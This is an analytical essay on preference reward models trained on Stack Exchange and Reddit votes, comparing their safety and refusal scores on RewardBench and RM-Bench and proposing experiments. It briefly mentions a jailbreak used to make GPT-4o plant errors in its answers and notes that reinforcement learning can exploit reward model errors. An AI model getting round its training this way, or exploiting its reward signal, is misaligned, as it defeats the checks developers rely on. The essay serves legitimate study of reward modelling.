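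The researchers suggest that the larger model's mixed safety results may come from WorldPM's caution towards pseudo-harmful requests. The results on innocent requests don't support this very well. Starting from votes improved accuracy on them with HelpSteer2, made no difference with UltraFeedback, and lowered accuracy by about two prompts with RLHFlow. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly removed any caution the model learned from votes, as one would expect from Bai and colleagues' finding that later comparisons can override an earlier preference.

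### Planted errors and honesty

The chat part of RM-Bench was the closest the project came to testing honesty. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer factual questions, then used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's training) to make it insert errors into its own answers. People checked that the original was right and the altered version wrong, which left 129 pairs. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, a reward model can't do well just by recognising which language model wrote the reply.

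Trained on votes alone, WorldPM got about 90% of these pairs right. Fine-tuning on human comparisons then lowered the larger model's accuracy to between 79% and 85%, depending on which comparisons were used. Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning disrupted what the model had learned and pulled its accuracy towards what the comparisons alone would produce. Adding human comparisons may therefore weaken a model's ability to spot errors.

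After fine-tuning, the benefit of having started with votes depends heavily on style control:

| Model and comparisons | Planted errors, no style control | Planted errors, with style control |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, HelpSteer2 | 51.94 → 65.12 | 78.29 → 82.17 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 57.36 → 66.67 | 80.23 → 81.01 |
| 7B, RLHFlow | 56.98 → 66.67 | 82.17 → 82.56 |
| 72B, HelpSteer2 | 77.52 → 75.97 | 81.01 → 82.17 |
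| 72B, UltraFeedback | 70.93 → 70.54 | 80.23 → 79.46 |
| 72B, RLHFlow | 77.13 → 75.58 | 85.66 → 84.50 |

Votes raised the smaller model's accuracy by 9 to 13 points without style control, but by less than 4 with it. The false answers in this test are longer on average (489 tokens compared with 423), so a model that favours length tends to pick the false one. Votes seem to have helped the smaller model mainly by weakening that preference, and to have made it only a little better at recognising false statements. That is still useful to a developer, because the model becomes less likely to choose a false answer for its length. The larger model got no clear benefit with or without style control, and with 129 pairs a change of two points is only two or three answers.

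A reward model trained on votes can also correct people's mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a + c must divide b + d if a divides b and c divides d. It doesn't have to, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. A visitor to Chatbot Arena preferred a reply with a false proof to one with a counterexample. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the counterexample a 93% chance of winning. The researchers picked this example, so it doesn't show how often WorldPM is right when people are wrong.

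Detecting planted errors is useful for honesty, because training against a reward model that scores wrong dates lower discourages an assistant from making dates up. But in this test, WorldPM always had a correct answer to compare with the false one. When an assistant doesn't know the answer, every candidate reply may be wrong except one that admits ignorance, and the test doesn't show whether WorldPM would score that reply highest. The test also doesn't cover popular misconceptions or calibration.

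### Reinforcement learning with WorldPM

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to the assistant, first by using the fine-tuned reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from Qwen2.5 assistants. On Arena Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult questions, the answers chosen by the 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored 70.3 if the model had been trained on votes beforehand and 65.9 if it hadn't. At 72 billion parameters, the gain was only 1.2 points, from 88.5 to 89.7.

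They then fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one of them starting from WorldPM, on Alibaba's private comparisons. They used each one to train QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

| Test of the assistant | Reward model without votes | Reward model with votes |
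|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (private) | 60.06 | 62.37 |
| Code (private) | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| Open questions (private) | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| Creative writing (private) | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| Following instructions (private) | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 |

The assistant trained with votes did better on all eight tests, most clearly on code. None of them measures harmlessness or honesty, so the assistant may have become more willing to help with dangerous requests, more cautious about innocent ones, or neither. The reward models' small changes on safety pairs don't show which, because reinforcement learning can exploit reward model errors that a fixed set of pairs doesn't reveal.

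Wang and colleagues note that developers can now check mathematics and code with automatic rules and look up facts, so they depend less on reward models for these tasks. They consider reward models indispensable where nobody can write an accurate rule, and expect better annotation to help more there than further scaling of pretraining data. By their account, then, votes helped most where developers have alternatives to reward models. Deciding when to refuse seems closer to the problems that lack an accurate rule.

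### Outside tests and later pretraining methods

The team published the vote-trained model, *WorldPM 72B*, and three fine-tuned versions, one for each set of comparisons, so anyone with enough computing power can test them. Published tests by others appear to be rare. The closest to an independent test is in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with WorldPM, all at Fudan.

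Dou and colleagues compared the UltraFeedback version of WorldPM with their own reward model, POLAR, which they pretrained without votes. During pretraining, POLAR receives a reference answer from one language model and two more answers to the same prompt, one from the same model and one from a different model. It learns to score the same model's answer higher. Afterwards, people rank three answers to each prompt, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst, using the best as the reference.

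They avoided preferences at the pretraining stage because for any standard people use to rank answers, there is another that reverses the ranking, so pretraining on one standard can't suit every later purpose. For example, when a request is dangerous, the reply that ranks higher for helpfulness often ranks lower for harmlessness.

In reinforcement learning with four different assistants, WorldPM produced a higher average score across 20 benchmarks than any of the four other existing reward models. This supports its makers' claim that it is a good basis for training assistants, although it was also by far the largest of the five. POLAR did better still with a tenth as many parameters. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 47.4 before this training, 49.6 after training with WorldPM and 56.3 after training with the 7-billion-parameter POLAR.

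POLAR had an advantage because it compared each of the assistant's answers with a good reference answer. For one assistant, Dou and colleagues measured the effects of references and pretraining separately. With a reward model that had neither, the assistant averaged 59.7. Adding references raised the average to 60.8, and adding pretraining as well raised it to 63.2. With WorldPM, the average was 60.5. The six categories in their main results are general tasks, instructions, code, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, so this comparison doesn't test safety either.

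In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Kakade, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without human judgements. They cut web pages in two and trained the model to score the true continuation of a passage above continuations taken from other passages. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text, less than a thousandth of what WorldPM used, raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points. The largest gains were in mathematics, up to 16.1 points, but the researchers also report consistent improvements on safety pairs.

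Nobody voted on those web pages, and the text was mostly about mathematics, so it is harder to attribute WorldPM's safety scores to votes. Training a language model to tell replies that fit a prompt from replies that don't may be enough to bring out knowledge it already has about dangerous requests. Askell and colleagues found a hint of this in 2021, when training on pairs of human-written and machine-written comments transferred better to some tasks than training on real vote pairs. To test this explanation, researchers could train one copy of Qwen2.5 on Stack Exchange votes and another on the same answers paired with answers to other questions, then compare the two on dangerous and innocent requests.

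*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on people's real conversations with assistants. These models matched or beat conventional ones without any annotated pairs, but the paper's main results table has no separate safety scores. *RewardBench 2* would suit tests of such models better than the original RewardBench, because reward models score about 20 points lower on it, which leaves more room for differences between them.

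## Why the 2023 and 2025 results disagree

SteamSHP usually scored a harmful answer above a refusal, and WorldPM usually did the opposite. Both learned from forum votes, but they differ in almost everything else. SteamSHP-XL started from FLAN-T5 and trained on at most 125,000 examples, which included paid comparisons as well as Reddit votes. WorldPM started from Qwen2.5 and trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The best-supported explanation is that the two teams started from different language models. The choice of forum probably mattered too. But neither team published refusal scores for models that differ in only one of these ways, so it is still unclear how much each difference contributed.

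### The test

The two models score very differently on the same test, RewardBench's safety pairs, so the choice of test didn't cause the disagreement. SteamSHP-XL scored the refusal higher for 12% of the requests that should be refused. WorldPM must have done so for at least 85% of them, even if all its errors were on those requests.

The choice of test does affect how large the gap looks. Meta measured SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, which are much noisier, so comparing it with 90% exaggerates the difference. Wang and colleagues didn't use those pairs as a benchmark, so there is no WorldPM score to compare directly with the 34.2%.

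Reward models could also be choosing by style, since formatting alone can change whether a model prefers a refusal. Liu and colleagues tested the open reward model internlm2-7b-reward on RM-Bench's innocent requests. It scored the answer above the refusal 94.9% of the time when the answer had the more elaborate style, but only 49.0% of the time when the refusal did. Other models are much less sensitive to style. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 89.6%. A model like internlm2-7b-reward would do badly on dangerous requests whenever the refusal was short and the harmful reply was long and tidy. SteamSHP may be such a model.

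Style can't explain most of WorldPM's lead, though. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, correcting for length and formatting raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs by 1.6 to 8.8 points. They don't say whether the score of over 90% for votes alone includes this correction. If it does, the uncorrected score might be in the low 80s, still more than twice SteamSHP's.

### Paid comparisons and model size

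If Anthropic's paid helpfulness comparisons caused SteamSHP's failure, a reward model trained on those comparisons alone should fail in the same way. Lambert and colleagues tested one that may fit, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, which, judging by its name, is a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. It scored the refusal higher for only 22% of the requests that should be refused, and the answer higher for 79% of the innocent requests. That is close to SteamSHP's pattern, apparently without any forum votes. This is only suggestive, because the training data may also have included Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. If the helpfulness comparisons did cause the failure, the SteamSHP and WorldPM results don't really conflict about votes.

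Model size is a weaker explanation. The smallest WorldPM model has 1.5 billion parameters, about half as many as SteamSHP-XL, yet Wang and colleagues report that its loss on RewardBench's safety pairs fell continuously as it trained on more votes. They don't give its final accuracy, which may have been well below that of the larger models. But if votes taught every small model to prefer harmful answers, the loss of the smallest WorldPM model should have risen.

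### What Qwen2.5 learned before the votes

Google released FLAN-T5 in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so its training text can't have contained many examples of an AI assistant refusing a request. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, when web pages presumably contained many such examples. A newer model may therefore already associate dangerous requests with refusals, and training on almost any reasonable preference data might be enough to make its scores reflect that association.

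If so, the subject of the votes shouldn't matter much, and Wang and colleagues found that it didn't on Stack Exchange. On RewardBench, the model trained on all the sites scored 84.4. Training only on the mathematics site or only on Stack Overflow gave 83.3, and training on the 170 or so smaller sites gave 85.7. This suggests that the models' knowledge of dangerous requests came mostly from Qwen2.5.

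The averages could hide a difference in safety, though, since a model trained on mathematics might improve at reasoning and get worse on safety. Wang and colleagues interpret the result differently, concluding that people in one forum community have consistent preferences whatever the topic. On that view, votes on proofs train a reward model to score clear and relevant answers highly in general. This could explain good results in chat, but it's less obvious how those votes would train a model to prefer refusals, since a refusal leaves the question unanswered.

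The Qwen2.5 models that did well on safety without being trained on forum votes provide clearer evidence. Even without style correction, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the refusal higher for at least 74% of the RewardBench requests that should be refused. Peking University's "beaver" reward model, which is the same size and was also trained on judgements of helpfulness, did so for only 16.5%.

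Comparing those two models doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because their training data also differed. The Peking University annotators judged harm separately from helpfulness, while some HelpSteer2 annotators may have given dangerous replies lower helpfulness scores.

The course of training fits the same explanation. WorldPM's safety scores on RewardBench levelled off early, while the largest model kept improving on mathematics and code. This would happen if a modest number of votes brought out what the base model had already learned about safety, while further votes kept adding new information about correct answers. But the timing is only weak support, because scores would also level off if the safety test left little room for improvement.

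### How much of a base model survives

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether reward models keep the leanings of their base models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. They then compared how words about individual achievement, such as "success", ranked against words about relationships, such as "friends".

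All ten reward models they tested were among the leaders on RewardBench. Those built on Meta's Llama ranked the achievement words higher, and the relationship words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

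Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, both before and after instruction training. To check the cause, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs.

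Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. So the number of pairs needed to override those leanings probably depends on the training method.

How far this applies to refusals is uncertain. WorldPM may have kept a preference about refusals from Qwen2.5, even though it trained on about 150 times as many pairs as it took to make Llama's and Gemma's preferences converge. Training on votes can remove an inherited preference only if something in the votes counteracts it, and Stack Exchange may contain very few comparisons between a refusal and an answer. However, ordinary preference data presumably contains few direct comparisons between love and freedom, and the gap between those words narrowed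 anyway. Christian and colleagues measured one-word replies about values, so their experiment makes inherited preferences about refusal plausible but doesn't demonstrate them.

### Reddit and Stack Exchange

The base model can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit votes produced a clearly worse reward model than Stack Exchange votes did on the same base model. The RMB benchmark gives the best indication of the effect on harmlessness, because it measures only helpfulness and harmlessness. The Stack Exchange model averaged 76.7 and the Reddit model 59.5. If the two parts count equally, the Stack Exchange model must have scored at least 53.4% on harmlessness, even with a perfect helpfulness score, so it can't have had a reversed preference on this test. The Reddit model could have scored 70% on harmlessness only if it scored 49% on helpfulness. That seems unlikely for a model trained on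 which comments people upvoted, so its harmlessness score was probably much lower and may have been below 50%.

Part of the difference could be noise. Wang and colleagues describe no timing rule like the Stanford team's, so some of their Reddit labels may reflect only which comment came first. Reddit's jokes and throwaway remarks would add more noise. However, noise pulls accuracy towards 50%, so it can help explain a weak Reddit model but not SteamSHP's reversed preference.

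Wang and colleagues found relatively few very short replies on Stack Exchange and suggest that moderators remove those that lack substance. Because the site has fewer quips and one-line dismissals, its votes are less likely to train a model to score short replies low. On Reddit, many short comments get fewer votes than fuller ones, so a model trained there might score a two-line refusal low, as it would a lazy comment. If this is how the forum matters, lengthening the refusals should improve the Reddit model's safety scores more than the Stack Exchange model's.

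### Refusals in forum data

Pairs of forum replies in which one refuses and the other answers are probably rare, partly because people seldom post refusals. Also, most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply, according to Wang and colleagues, so they can't produce a pair. A dangerous question that moderators close after the first reply can't produce one either.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs involve harmful requests or refusals. If one pair in 10,000 compared a refusal with an answer, WorldPM's 15 million pairs would contain 1,500 such comparisons, while a training set of 125,000 would contain 12 or 13. WorldPM could then have learned something about refusals from the votes, while SteamSHP would have had almost no chance to do so. Whether WorldPM learned to favour refusals would depend on which replies the voters preferred.

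Forums may also contain answers that resemble refusals. If somebody asks how to bypass a fuse that keeps blowing, a popular answer might advise against it and explain what is probably wrong with the wiring. Somebody who asks how to write their own encryption may get similar advice. These replies decline the request but give a reason and an alternative, much like the refusals that Anthropic's researchers wanted from their assistants. Votes for such answers could teach a reward model that the best reply sometimes doesn't do what the user asked. This is speculation until someone counts these answers and checks their votes.

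A lack of refusals in the training data can hurt a reward model, and a good base model doesn't fully make up for it. Lambert and colleagues tested two chat models, zephyr-7b-alpha and zephyr-7b-beta, as reward models. They report that the two differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, and they attribute the difference in safety scores to the removal of refusals. The alpha version favoured the refusal for 66% of the requests that call for one, and the beta version for only 49%. Both favoured the answer for about 97% of the innocent requests.

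A shortage of refusals can't by itself explain why the SteamSHP and WorldPM results disagree, because both models were trained on forums where refusals are presumably scarce. It does help explain why votes improved WorldPM's results so unevenly after fine-tuning. Most of Stack Exchange's content comes from its programming and mathematics sites, where voters can often check whether an answer works. Their votes therefore contain information about correctness that a few thousand paid comparisons might not cover. The votes contain much less information about refusals, which Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 already handled well. One would therefore expect small gains on safety, with the score on any particular test rising or falling by a point by chance.

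### Does safety training have to undo the votes?

Training on votes could also interfere with later training, as training on badly scrambled rankings did in Anthropic's 2021 symbol experiment. If votes teach a reward model to rank compliance above refusal, training on safety comparisons would first have to reverse that ranking. The damage should fade as the number of safety comparisons grows.

WorldPM already scored refusals highly on dangerous requests, so fine-tuning had little to reverse. The results after fine-tuning also don't show the expected damage from votes, even with HelpSteer2, the smallest set of comparisons, which should have left the most room for it. With that set, training on votes first raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 82.8% to 90.5% without style correction.

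RM-Bench's dangerous requests show a faint sign of a conflict. Without style correction, pretraining on votes lowered accuracy in four of Wang and colleagues' six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. The largest drop was three prompts out of 284, so this could easily be chance. A conflict is more plausible for a model like SteamSHP, which initially preferred compliance by a wide margin. Reversing that preference need not be slow, however, since 42,000 harmlessness comparisons were enough to make Anthropic's vote-pretrained models of 2022 prefer unhelpful replies.

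### An experiment that could separate the causes

Christian and colleagues kept the preference data constant and changed the base model. Researchers could extend their design by training every combination of several base models and several datasets with the same settings.

Three base models of about 3 billion parameters would be enough for a first test: FLAN-T5-XL, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Pythia's training text was collected by 2020, before chatbots' refusals were common online. Pythia generates text in the same basic way as Qwen2.5, whereas FLAN-T5 has a different architecture and had already learned to follow instructions. If Pythia behaved like FLAN-T5, the age of the training text would be a more likely cause of the disagreement than the architecture.

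Each base model would train separately on five sets of 40,000 pairs:

- Reddit votes from the Stanford Human Preferences data
- votes from all of Stack Exchange
- votes from its mathematics site
- Anthropic's paid helpfulness comparisons
- Stack Exchange answers paired with answers to other questions, which teach relevance without using votes

Repeating each combination three times takes 45 training runs. Christian and colleagues trained reward models of similar size by adjusting a small number of added parameters, so a university team could probably afford the runs.

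The main result would be how often each model scores the refusal higher on RewardBench's 490 dangerous or offensive requests, without style correction. The 250 innocent requests would need a separate score, to catch models that simply prefer refusals. With 490 pairs, the standard error is at most 2.3 points, so a difference as large as the one between SteamSHP and WorldPM would be unmistakable. The explanations lead to different expectations:

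| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5 favours refusals after training on any of the five sets, and the older models don't |
| Forum | Stack Exchange votes lead to more preference for refusals than Reddit votes on all three base models |
| Paid comparisons | Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons fall far below 50%, and those trained only on Reddit votes don't |
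| Length | The preference for harmful answers disappears when the refusal is as long and as well formatted as the answer |

RM-Bench has three versions of each reply, which would make the length comparison straightforward. Researchers could also compare the probabilities each base model gives to a refusal and to a harmful answer before training it. They would need to average over the words in each reply, since longer texts have lower probabilities. If the older models assign much lower probabilities to refusals than Qwen2.5 does, and the trained reward models differ in the same way, that would be good evidence that the preference came from the base model.

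The team could test whether missing refusals matter by adding 40, 400 or 4,000 pairs in which a refusal beats a harmful answer, removing the same number of ordinary pairs each time. They could also run a version in which the harmful answer is labeled as better. The results would show how many such votes a forum needs before they affect a reward model. A search of the Stack Exchange and Reddit data could then show whether either has close to that many.

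Finally, the team would fine-tune all the models, along with copies that skipped the first stage, on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 safety comparisons. If votes teach the models a ranking that later training has to undo, the models that began far below 50% on refusals should do worse than those copies after 500 comparisons and catch up by 50,000. These runs would still use far fewer votes than WorldPM did, so the team would need to repeat the most informative combinations with several million pairs to learn whether the number of votes changes the result.
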